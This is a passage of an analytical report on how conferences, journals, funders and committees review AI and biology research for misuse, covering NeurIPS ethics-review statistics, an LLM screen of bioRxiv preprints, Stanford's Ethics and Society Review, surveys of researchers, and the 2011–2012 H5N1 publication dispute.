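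Anthropic's later judgements followed the same pattern, but with less confidence. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category. It again judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

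In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview gives some grounds for that doubt. The red team and the trial participants worked with an earlier version of the model because their work took so long, and Anthropic relied on automated tests to confirm that the released version was comparable. But Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores, so those tests could no longer detect a further jump.

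## What the records of review bodies show

Conferences, journals, funders and university committees provide the only check on most research outside the large AI companies. Several of these bodies have published how many projects they flagged and what happened next. Almost all of them flagged few projects, either because dangerous research is rare or because reviewers miss it.

### Flags at NeurIPS

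NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the advisers received 13 of the more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of broader impact or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues don't say whether ethics was the reason for the four rejections.

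From 2021, ethics reviewers looked at every flagged paper, even those with little chance of acceptance, so the later counts are much higher. These are the figures for the main track:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for any ethical issue | Flagged for harmful applications | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 52 (0.57%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) | 47 (0.45%) | None |
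| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) | 76 (0.62%) | None |

The first row comes from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the other two come from NeurIPS (2023). The 2022 chairs had earlier reported a higher total for their year, 419 flagged papers.

"Harmful applications" is short for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which covers not only misuse but also systems that do harm when they work as intended, such as tools for police profiling. But reviewers may have filed some misuse under privacy and security. The rise from 47 to 76 may come from a change in the form. In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. In 2022 they named none for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for 38.

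Across both tracks, the share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. The organisers interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the share could also have fallen because reviewers were less attentive.

Many of the flags were false alarms. In 2021, some reviewers flagged papers for poorly presented results. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers. Reviewers flagged more than 112 papers in 2022 without giving a reason.

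Ethics reviewers agreed with each other fairly well. When two of them read the same paper in 2021, both ticked a box for "no ethical issue" in about 35% of cases, neither did in 39%, and only one did in the remaining 26%. That gives a kappa of about 0.49.

The technical reviewers were much less consistent about which papers to flag. As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Kappa is about 0.11, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

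These numbers also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, using a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate how many fish there are by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that about 35% of flags were wrong, which leaves 15 sound flags from the first committee and 14 from the second, and that all three shared flags were sound. The second committee then found 3 of the first committee's 15 papers, which suggests a sensitivity of 20%. About 15 × 14 / 3 = 70 of the 882 papers would have an ethical issue. With so few shared flags, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The 20% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because both committees will tend to notice the same obvious cases. It also covers all ethical issues, and reviewers may be better or worse at noticing misuse in particular.

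The organisers found some of the missed papers themselves by searching submissions for keywords late in the process. These included papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Technical reviewers have therefore overlooked papers like the voice lab's before, even though a simple keyword search could find them. Bengio, Raji and colleagues recommended that future organisers run such searches early and systematically, and the 2022 chairs ran keyword searches again.

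### How often authors discussed misuse

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Authors opted out for a quarter of theory papers and 2% of papers on applications, which is roughly what one would hope for. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail.

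The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the collection, so at most 6% of statements contain it. "Privacy" occurs 403 times. Authors can describe misuse in other words, so the count for "malicious" is only a rough guide to how often they considered it.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They identified misuse by malicious actors as a recurring theme but did not count how many statements raised it. The closest category they counted was effects on the media, mainly through misinformation, which 18 statements (6%) discussed. Bias came up in 72 statements (24%) and efficiency in 90 (30%).

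Authors who mentioned misuse sometimes did so in a brief caveat at the end of a list of benefits. One team wrote that any reinforcement learning method, including theirs, might have military uses. Another argued in a single sentence that its method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. The team gave no comparison to support this marginal-risk argument.

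The statements became optional in 2021. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found that 768 accepted papers (33%) included one. In a random sample of 231 statements, 33 (14%) mentioned malicious actors. If the sample is typical, about 5% of all accepted papers had a statement that mentioned deliberate misuse.

Authors repeatedly named a few familiar harms, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, although at least one mentioned biochemical weapons. In the whole sample, 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce some harm, and only five (2%) described one that the authors had already put in place. One of those five described a more efficient algorithm to save energy, a measure unrelated to misuse.

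None of these studies shows how many authors *should* have discussed misuse. Many NeurIPS papers prove theorems or speed up general methods, so 5% might be a reasonable share. The narrow range of harms is more worrying, because it suggests that authors were repeating what they had read elsewhere rather than thinking through their own projects.

Researchers in other fields have had similar trouble. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for British grants had to list potential environmental, health, societal and other impacts of their work. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal ones. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. The few who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

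### Whether ethics reviews changed papers

Liu and colleagues also read all the public ethics reviews from 2021, a total of 96 reviews of 50 papers. The reviewers mostly wanted more text:

| What the ethics reviewer recommended | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Adding material | 64 of 96 |
| Identifying or discussing an issue | 49 of 96 |
| Steps towards reducing harm | 26 of 96 |
| Removing material | 6 of 96 |

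A review can appear in several rows. The removals included an example of an attack, a dataset that its makers had withdrawn, and experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

One of the papers was on voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. An ethics reviewer warned that racists could use the technology to abuse and harass people. Another team, whose reviewer was worried about surveillance, replied with a list of benefits that included conversation with people who cannot produce a voice. The voice conversion lab would probably give the same answer. Helping these people is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't address the reviewer's concern, since the lab could help them without giving strangers the model weights.

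In response to 56 of the 96 reviews, authors agreed to adopt at least some of the suggestions. The conference checked whether they had done so only if it had accepted the paper conditionally. In 2021 it conditionally accepted eight main-track papers and later gave all eight final acceptance. In the one case that ended in rejection, the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final deadline.

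Ethics review therefore certainly changed some papers, and it probably added paragraphs to several dozen more. It is unknown how many of the changes reduced the risk of misuse. The public reviews are also a skewed sample, because they come mostly from accepted papers, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers remain private. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, but ethical concerns may not explain the gap, because some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

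The organisers called the process educational rather than prohibitive and never intended it to block many papers. By that standard, a single rejection does not mean it failed. Luccioni and colleagues add that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said it helped prompt their own internal reviews.

The reasoning in some reviews is a bigger problem than the number of rejections. In 14 of the 96, the reviewer noted that the issue applied to a whole field as well as the paper. One reviewer accepted that people could misuse a certain kind of image generator, but wrote that this was not unique to such models and was no reason to reject the paper. This reasoning is fair to the authors, but it gives the conference no way to act on small risks that add up.

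### What German committees advised

German universities and institutes consult their committees for ethics in security-relevant research before or during a project, when it is easier to change. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 122 such committees or comparable bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. In four surveys, the institutions reported at least 124 cases from 2016 to 2023, or about one per committee. Nine of these cases received outright negative advice.

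The true number is higher because many institutions did not respond. In the survey for 2022 and 2023, 72 of 142 contact persons took part, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 committees. They reported at least 30 projects, all from 11 committees. If the committees at the other institutions handled projects at the same rate, the total for those two years would be about 62.

At least seven of the 30 projects received approval without conditions, and 11 received it with conditions. Committees advised against parts of two others and against two entirely. Of the last two, one was an energy project that the committee considered clearly an arms collaboration, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with their country's military. Neither refusal was about strangers misusing published results, so negative advice is a poor measure, at least in this period, of how often committees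 identified potential for misuse.

The conditions that committees set are better evidence. Committees asked researchers who experiment with potential pandemic pathogens to show them any risky results before publication. They sometimes recommended publishing less, using a higher biosafety level than the state authority required, or not creating pathogen variants that nobody had described before. This advice is not binding, but if researchers follow it, it directly reduces what an outsider could learn or steal.

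The report contains almost nothing on AI. Two of the 30 projects were in computer science, but the report does not describe them, and the contact persons gave no subject for another 15. AI does appear among the report's illustrative examples, which include a system that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs and software that finds security flaws. In a simulated consultation, some members of the national committee that supports the local ones also tried the national committee's guiding questions on an AI study of toxic molecules. The exercise was useful, but it doesn't show how a local committee would respond to a real lab that wanted to release a voice model.

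Many researchers may not know that they can ask for advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, contact persons rated the visibility of their own committees below 50 on average, and a quarter rated it below 30. Low case numbers are therefore weak support for Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's conclusion that research of concern is a rare exception in universities and institutes, though they may be right.

### Biology journals and funders

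Journal screening depends less on authors coming forward. The American Society for Microbiology publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. It uses software to search each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, such as the names of pathogens and toxins on an official US list. Staff also go through a set of questions about the manuscript's dual-use potential. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the paper and may pass it to a panel that includes current and former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

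Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, report that the society had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial. An editorial can explain why the editors thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but it doesn't make the methods harder to copy.

Rappert collected earlier figures that show the same pattern. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the society's journals after 2003, three went to additional biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, had flagged three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and decided that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009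 and early 2014 it flagged two more, and rejected both on scientific merit.

Rappert finds these numbers remarkable because US spending on biodefence research had risen by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of the money paid for the kind of work most likely to raise concern. Yet people kept debating the same few experiments. He attributes the low counts mainly to how reviewers identify and describe security problems, how they weigh benefits against risks, and which values they take into account. Reviewers also lack information about how earlier reviews turned out. The official frameworks included an instruction to weigh future harms against future benefits, but no method for doing so.

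His account also shows a circular argument. In 2007 the US biosecurity advisory board proposed that lead researchers be the first to assess their own projects. Because earlier reviews had found so little, the board expected few projects to qualify as dual-use research of concern and concluded that this first assessment should not take long. But a quick assessment by the researcher is likely to miss cases, and the low count then seems to justify keeping the assessment quick. Meanwhile, several scientific and medical organisations were warning that researchers were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work.

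The US policy of July 2026 keeps this first step but adds audits, which could provide a separate count of missed cases if the auditors publish how many they find. The policy also changes the categories, so future counts will be hard to compare with past ones. The records will contain little about AI research because the policy doesn't cover most of it.

### A language model reads 1,000 preprints

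Human reviewers rarely have time to look again at papers that nobody flagged. A language model does, and Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used one to search for dual-use content on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and worked in two stages:

1. A keyword filter looked for agents, techniques and policy terms taken from the US policy of 2024 and an international export-control list. It kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.
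2. GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine came from the definition of dual-use research of concern and three from the definition of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The team devised the other five, which cover details such as production methods. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time.

The team flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. It flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints (23.2%), of which 114 reached that score on at least one of the nine criteria for research of concern.

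Sharma and colleagues checked the method in several ways, but none of the checks shows that the flags are right. They had models score 500 random preprints that the keyword filter had excluded, and 500 from a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The two groups averaged 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the screened preprints. The method can therefore recognise papers that have nothing to do with dangerous biology. Distinguishing a worrying virology paper from an ordinary one is harder. The team would have needed experts to read a sample of both to test this, but human readers did no large-scale check.

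The scores also depended on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the screened preprints an average score of 0.19 instead of 1.16, so it would probably have flagged far fewer. GPT-4.1's own scores sometimes varied when it repeated the scoring. The team measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

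With 17 criteria, a paper also has 17 chances to be flagged. One flagged preprint investigated how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, which is a legitimate public health question. The team says its flags show where sensitive information is available, not what anyone could do with it. Screening abstracts can also miss risky papers, because the details most useful to an attacker are usually in the methods section, which the model did not see. The team suggests that biosafety committees use such tools to choose which submissions experts read first, which is sensible as long as nobody treats a low score as clearance.

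### Three explanations for the low counts

The scan allows the model's flag rate to be compared with those of human reviewers. If the 1,000 preprints were typical of the 2,361, the model would have flagged about 270 of them as possible research of concern.

| Who screened | Papers | Flags for possible misuse | Flags per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology journals, sample after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 2 |
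| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 4 |
| Language model, 2024–2025 | 52,713 | About 270 | 51 |
| NeurIPS main track, 2023 | 12,345 | 76 | 62 |

The rows measure different things. The model flagged sensitive detail, the biology editors looked for papers that might need special handling, and NeurIPS reviewers ticked a box that covers more than misuse. Still, the model flagged biology papers 13 to 27 times as often as the editors did, and that gap needs an explanation.

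**Concerning work is rare.** The best evidence comes from the microbiology journals. Their software searches every manuscript for listed pathogens, so a paper on one is noticed even if its reviewer is focused on the statistics. Some of the people who make the final judgement have advised the government on the same question. If papers that clearly should not be published were common, these journals should have found at least one by 2023.

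But editors would also reject no papers if they recognised the risky ones and published them anyway. The Nature group saw dual-use potential in 28 submissions and rejected none of them over it. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the experiment is over, the benefits are easy to describe and the misuse is hypothetical. The record therefore supports only the claim that editors seldom see a paper whose risks they think outweigh its benefits. A count of rejections can't establish whether they weigh the two correctly.

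There is little sign that funders and committees stop many dangerous projects before journals see them. If researchers or institutions removed dangerous work before submission, the bodies that see projects first should find more of it than journals do. But the Wellcome Trust, which sees proposals before the work begins, flagged only a handful in a decade, and most of the German committees that responded to the latest survey reported no cases.

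Researchers could still be dropping risky ideas before they tell anyone. Only 2% of the NeurIPS statements described a precaution already in place, which suggests that few AI authors had changed their work, but those statements come from people who went ahead and published. A lab that shelved its voice model would appear in none of these records. We can find out how often this happens only by asking researchers.

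For AI conferences, the explanation with the most direct support is that reviewers miss potential misuse. Two committees reading the same papers flagged almost entirely different ones, and keyword searches found papers on surveillance and synthetic voices that no reviewer had flagged. In Germany, the problem may start before review, because researchers who have never heard of their committee will not consult it.

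The evidence that editors missed papers is weaker in biology, because the model's lower bar for flagging a paper could explain most of the gap between the model and the editors. Until experts read some of the 232 flagged preprints, nobody can say how many dangerous papers the model found, if any.

These explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance probably differs between fields. At the microbiology journals, the rarity of concerning work and a high bar for rejection seem to explain most of the record. At NeurIPS, low flag rates are very weak evidence of how much concerning work there is, because technical reviewers are so unreliable at flagging it.

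A conference could estimate how many papers with serious misuse potential its reviewers miss by having experts read a random sample of the papers that nobody flagged. If NeurIPS had done this for 600 papers in 2021 and the experts had found no serious misuse potential, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of unflagged papers with such potential, or about 44 papers. With one reader per paper, this would have required 600 reviews, about a third more than the 452 ethics reviews the conference collected that year.

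## What researchers and institutions say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can reach researchers who changed or dropped a risky plan before anyone reviewed it, but the results depend on who replies and how candid they are. Surveys and interviews also show how researchers experience a review. One university has studied this experience in some detail.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

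Since 2020, researchers who win certain AI grants at Stanford University have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before they receive the money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Applicants submit their proposal with a statement of at least a page that describes the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, then explains how the project's design will reduce them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

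The funder first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to support. At least two professors, including one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals. Some applicants only receive comments, while others have to respond, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the funder makes the final decision.

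In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It required a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

Dual use, which the organisers defined as people co-opting the technology for nefarious purposes, was among the most common concerns. Researchers raised it in 10 of the 35 statements for small projects. In eight of the 35, panellists raised dual-use issues that the researchers had not mentioned. If none of those eight were among the 10, researchers raised dual use in 56% of the 18 projects where anyone did. The share would be higher if some panellists were adding a second kind of misuse to a statement that already named one.

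In one case, the panel let a project proceed without a reply to its feedback. The team planned to build models that interpret satellite and similar data for sustainability projects. It acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to train their own. Panellists objected that the team was assuming malicious users would prefer other datasets, and that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it. They suggested gathering evidence on existing surveillance.

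### What "influenced the design" means

After the first year, the organisers surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and heard from 23 projects. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in the journal version of *Ethics and Society Review* that 58% of respondents felt the process had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All respondents were willing to submit future projects (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), but of those whom the panel had not asked for a response, 37% would submit them only if the funder required it.

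The confidence intervals reflect the small number of answers but not any bias from who chose to answer. The share would be about 38% if nobody on the 12 projects that didn't answer felt any influence, and about 72% if everyone did.

Influence on the design could also mean changes that don't lower the risk of misuse. The interviews are more informative about what changed. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One had made privacy the central research question, another had changed how the team worked with local experts, and only one mentioned dual use. Six more expected the process to shape their work later. Another said that the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

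Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some participants had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Independent experts did not check whether the panel had missed a serious form of misuse, or whether the changes made serious misuse harder. A voice lab that recruited speakers of more dialects because of the ESR could truthfully report that the review had influenced its design, and still release a model that helps fraudsters.

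By 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals. Stanford HAI (2024), whose grants the ESR reviews, told the US National Science Foundation that "motivated misuse" had come up in 61% of its projects, second only to bias at 80%. If dangerous projects are rare, most projects that raise this concern are not dangerous, so the concern alone can't identify the ones that are. This matters less for the ESR, which exists mainly to coach researchers, than it would for a conference deciding which papers to investigate.

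The submission also contains the best example of the ESR catching misuse potential. A team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the statement's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR, which then began developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. Both the instructions and the panel contributed, and the team could still change the project at that stage.

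### Whether authors keep their promises

It is possible to check researchers' accounts against what they do next. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, did this for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers and their reviews. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later reappeared elsewhere. They then compared the two versions:

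| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly different wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| Different methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

In 25 cases the researchers also read the full exchange between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those changes out of the next version. This casts doubt on whether NeurIPS authors kept the promises they made to their ethics reviewers. Three authors agreed to an interview, and one said peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

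The 17% is compatible with the 58% at Stanford. Authors have usually completed most of their experiments by the time they submit a paper to ICLR, whereas the Stanford review came when researchers were applying for a grant, and they had to complete it to receive the money. The ICLR study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it covers every kind of ethical concern. Still, reviewers who want a lab to restrict access to its model need a way to check that it has done so after they lose their influence.

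### Concern without a routine

AI researchers generally support review in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and a strong majority wanted machine-learning institutions to assess potential harms before publication. But agreeing with this didn't commit respondents to anything, and surveys about researchers' own habits are less encouraging.

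Kaffee and colleagues ran the survey behind their dual-use checklist from April to June 2022, advertising it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of 256 people who started, 48 finished. Most worked in universities, PhD students were the largest group, and all but four were in Europe or North America.

Survey respondents easily thought of possible misuses. They often named manipulation through disinformation, oppression of marginalised groups, and surveillance by governments or companies, and some named fraud, censorship and military uses. Of the respondents, 77% said dual use was at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the largest group, 31.8%, said they took no steps. Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were unlikely to attract misuse, but did not explain how they could tell.

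Published work on the security of language technology is consistent with these answers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined papers in this area and found that most addressed dual use or misuse only as an afterthought, if at all. Security researchers study attacks, so one would expect them to consider misuse more than most researchers do.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a newer survey with even fewer responses. In October 2024, the survey went to a professional group of 400 to 500 people who work on software that writes text, and 23 replied. Three mentioned scams or phishing, and one said that better synthetic speech could lead to telephone spam. Two did not see the point of the survey. One compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The objection has some merit, but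 it doesn't help a lab judge how much its own model would add to the risk of misuse.

Interviews help explain why concern rarely leads to action. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, about half of them in AI, about unintended consequences in general, including misuse. All 20 considered it important to anticipate such consequences, and 18 had seen their own work have them, but none tried to anticipate them proactively. They discussed possible harms when someone happened to raise them in a meeting, or when a grant application or conference required a statement.

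The interviewees' two main reasons were that they knew of no set process for anticipating harm and that universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. One professor said junior faculty lacked the time to think about possible harms. Interviewees also tended to leave responsibility to others. Some students assumed their supervisors would notice any problems, while several professors thought students had learned enough in ethics courses.

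Others believed their good intentions made harm unlikely or that nobody would bother to misuse a research prototype. One language researcher argued that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would have used a different model. That may be true, but NeurIPS authors have made the same argument about marginal risk without a comparison to support it.

Three interviewees described ending a project or dropping an idea because of possible harm, and in one case a supervisor had rejected a student's idea because it could have negative uses. Some dangerous research therefore stops before any review body sees it. The twenty interviews can't show how often this happens, because Do and colleagues chose people to cover different specialities and levels of seniority rather than to represent the field.

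### Biosafety staff and journal editors

Biology has specialists whose job includes this kind of review, but many institutions have only one or two. In March and April 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed people who work in biosafety and biosecurity and analysed 520 responses from the United States. The rules then in force required institutions to review research for misuse only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and one of seven kinds of experiment. The survey included a question on whether institutions also reviewed work outside those lists:

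| Biosafety and biosecurity staff | Respondents whose institution did research covered by the policy | Respondents whose institution also reviewed other research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 45% |
| 3 | 21% | 49% |
| 4 | 43% | 66% |
| 5 or more | 56% | 56% |

One explanation is that a person working alone has no time for optional reviews. Another is that institutions with riskier research hire more staff and have more reason to look beyond the lists. Both are probably true, and the survey can't separate them.

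The wider reviews were also more common at universities, where about half of respondents (93 of 180) reported them, than at commercial organisations (7 of 25). Twenty-five answers are too few for a precise comparison, but a commercial lab could be doing unlisted work that nobody has examined for misuse.

The survey also suggests that specialists may not know what research their own institution does. Asked whether their workplace did research covered by the policy, 50 of 407 people said they didn't know. Only 17 of 295 respondents spent most of their time on biosecurity rather than biosafety. On average, respondents gave the policy 2.8 out of 5 for how effectively it reduces risk.

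Journal editors were even less prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 randomly selected life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review.

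These figures are more than a decade old, and some journals will have adopted policies since. Resnik and colleagues called on journals to adopt such policies, but Rappert objects that the group had not examined what existing reviews achieved. The objection is fair, because the microbiology journals have a detailed screening procedure that, by 2023, had never led to a rejection or redaction over dual use.

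### Problems the two fields share

People in both fields rely on committees that exist for another purpose. Several of Do and colleagues' interviewees trusted their university's institutional review board to notice harmful consequences. These boards protect people who take part in studies, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters that belonged with such a board, such as participants' consent. In biology, Ron Atlas, who co-wrote an influential 2004 report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that university biosafety committees tended to think only about safety. Germany has committees set up to review research for misuse, but their own contact persons consider them poorly known.

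Researchers also want more guidance. The Stanford interviewees most consistently asked for examples and more specific questions, and one complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks. The computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues wanted checklists and accounts of past mistakes. But none of these scientists had used the existing brainstorming tools, and the Stanford organisers suspected that many people who requested more material had not read what was available. Guidance is more likely to work if it comes in a form that researchers have to complete, as it did for the team working on toxic chemicals.

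Money and staff time are short as well. Among the language researchers, 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse. University biosafety staff rated the funding for oversight of dual-use research at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the legally required programme that controls dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Reviewing research for misuse need not take much work if a quick first check can clear most projects. Holtcamp describes two such checks at the US National Institutes of Health. In one, reviewers flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries for dual-use potential. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 safety registrations as possible research of concern, then cleared all the flagged ones after a closer look. At these rates the detailed reviews would be manageable, but the rates don't show whether the first check found the right projects.

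### Who answers, and how that changes the results

Most of these surveys missed more than half of the people they were meant to reach:

| Survey or interviews | Invited or started | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's small grants | 35 projects | 23 projects (66%) |
| US biosafety and biosecurity staff | 1,096 people | 541, some only in part (49%) |
| Life-science journals | 400 journals | 155 (39%) |
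| Kaffee and colleagues | 256 people | 48 (19%) |
| Nishi and colleagues' interviews | 25 authors | 3 (12%) |
| van Miltenburg | 400 to 500 people | 23 (about 5%) |

People who care about misuse are probably more likely to answer questions about it. Kaffee and colleagues expect this of their own survey, although it also attracted opponents, one of whom wrote "Please don't ruin science." If so, the share of language researchers who take no precautions may be higher than the 31.8% found among respondents. If journals with a policy were also more likely to reply, the share of all journals with one was lower than the 7.7% found among those that replied. It was 3% if none of the journals that didn't reply had a policy.

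Respondents may also want to look responsible. It is easier to tell an interviewer that anticipating harm is important than to admit to spending no time on it, as four of the 20 computer scientists did, so the admissions are more believable than the expressions of concern. Both biases mean that the real situation is probably worse than the answers suggest. This strengthens the evidence of low awareness and missing precautions, and weakens the favourable results, including the 58% at Stanford and the majority in favour of review before publication.

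A funder could avoid much of this problem by checking what grant holders do. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for Stanford's researchers to report each year on how their projects had changed compared with their original statements. If the voice lab had promised to give its model's weights only to speech clinics, the panel could read the next report and then search the main hosting sites for the model.

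## Cases in which misuse potential was caught, missed or disputed

Public arguments about whether to release certain projects have left a fuller record than any survey. The two best-known such arguments in biology began only after the experiments were finished.

### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar conclusions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The US government had paid for both projects, and inspectors had checked the laboratories' safety and security. But it was the editors of *Science* and *Nature* who took the question of publication to the government's biosecurity advisory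 board, after they received the manuscripts and saw that the results could help someone make a weapon, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. By then the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced his main result.

In December 2011 all 23 members of the board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work, and giving those details separately to scientists with a legitimate need. The journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written plan for supplying the details. No such plan worked out. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to pass the details on and that no agency was willing to do it.

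The board met again in March 2012 to read revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that his viruses appeared to be both. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority doubted that existing surveillance could use the data soon.

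Hearing from both authors and receiving a classified briefing changed the board's advice, but a third of the members still disagreed with the rest about what the data meant. The failed redaction shows that a voice lab planning to leave out its key training step should first find out who will hold the missing details and decide who may see them.

### Horsepox, 2016 to 2018

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government issued a policy meant to catch such projects when researchers apply for funding. But the policy applied only to government-funded work on a list of agents that did not include horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus.

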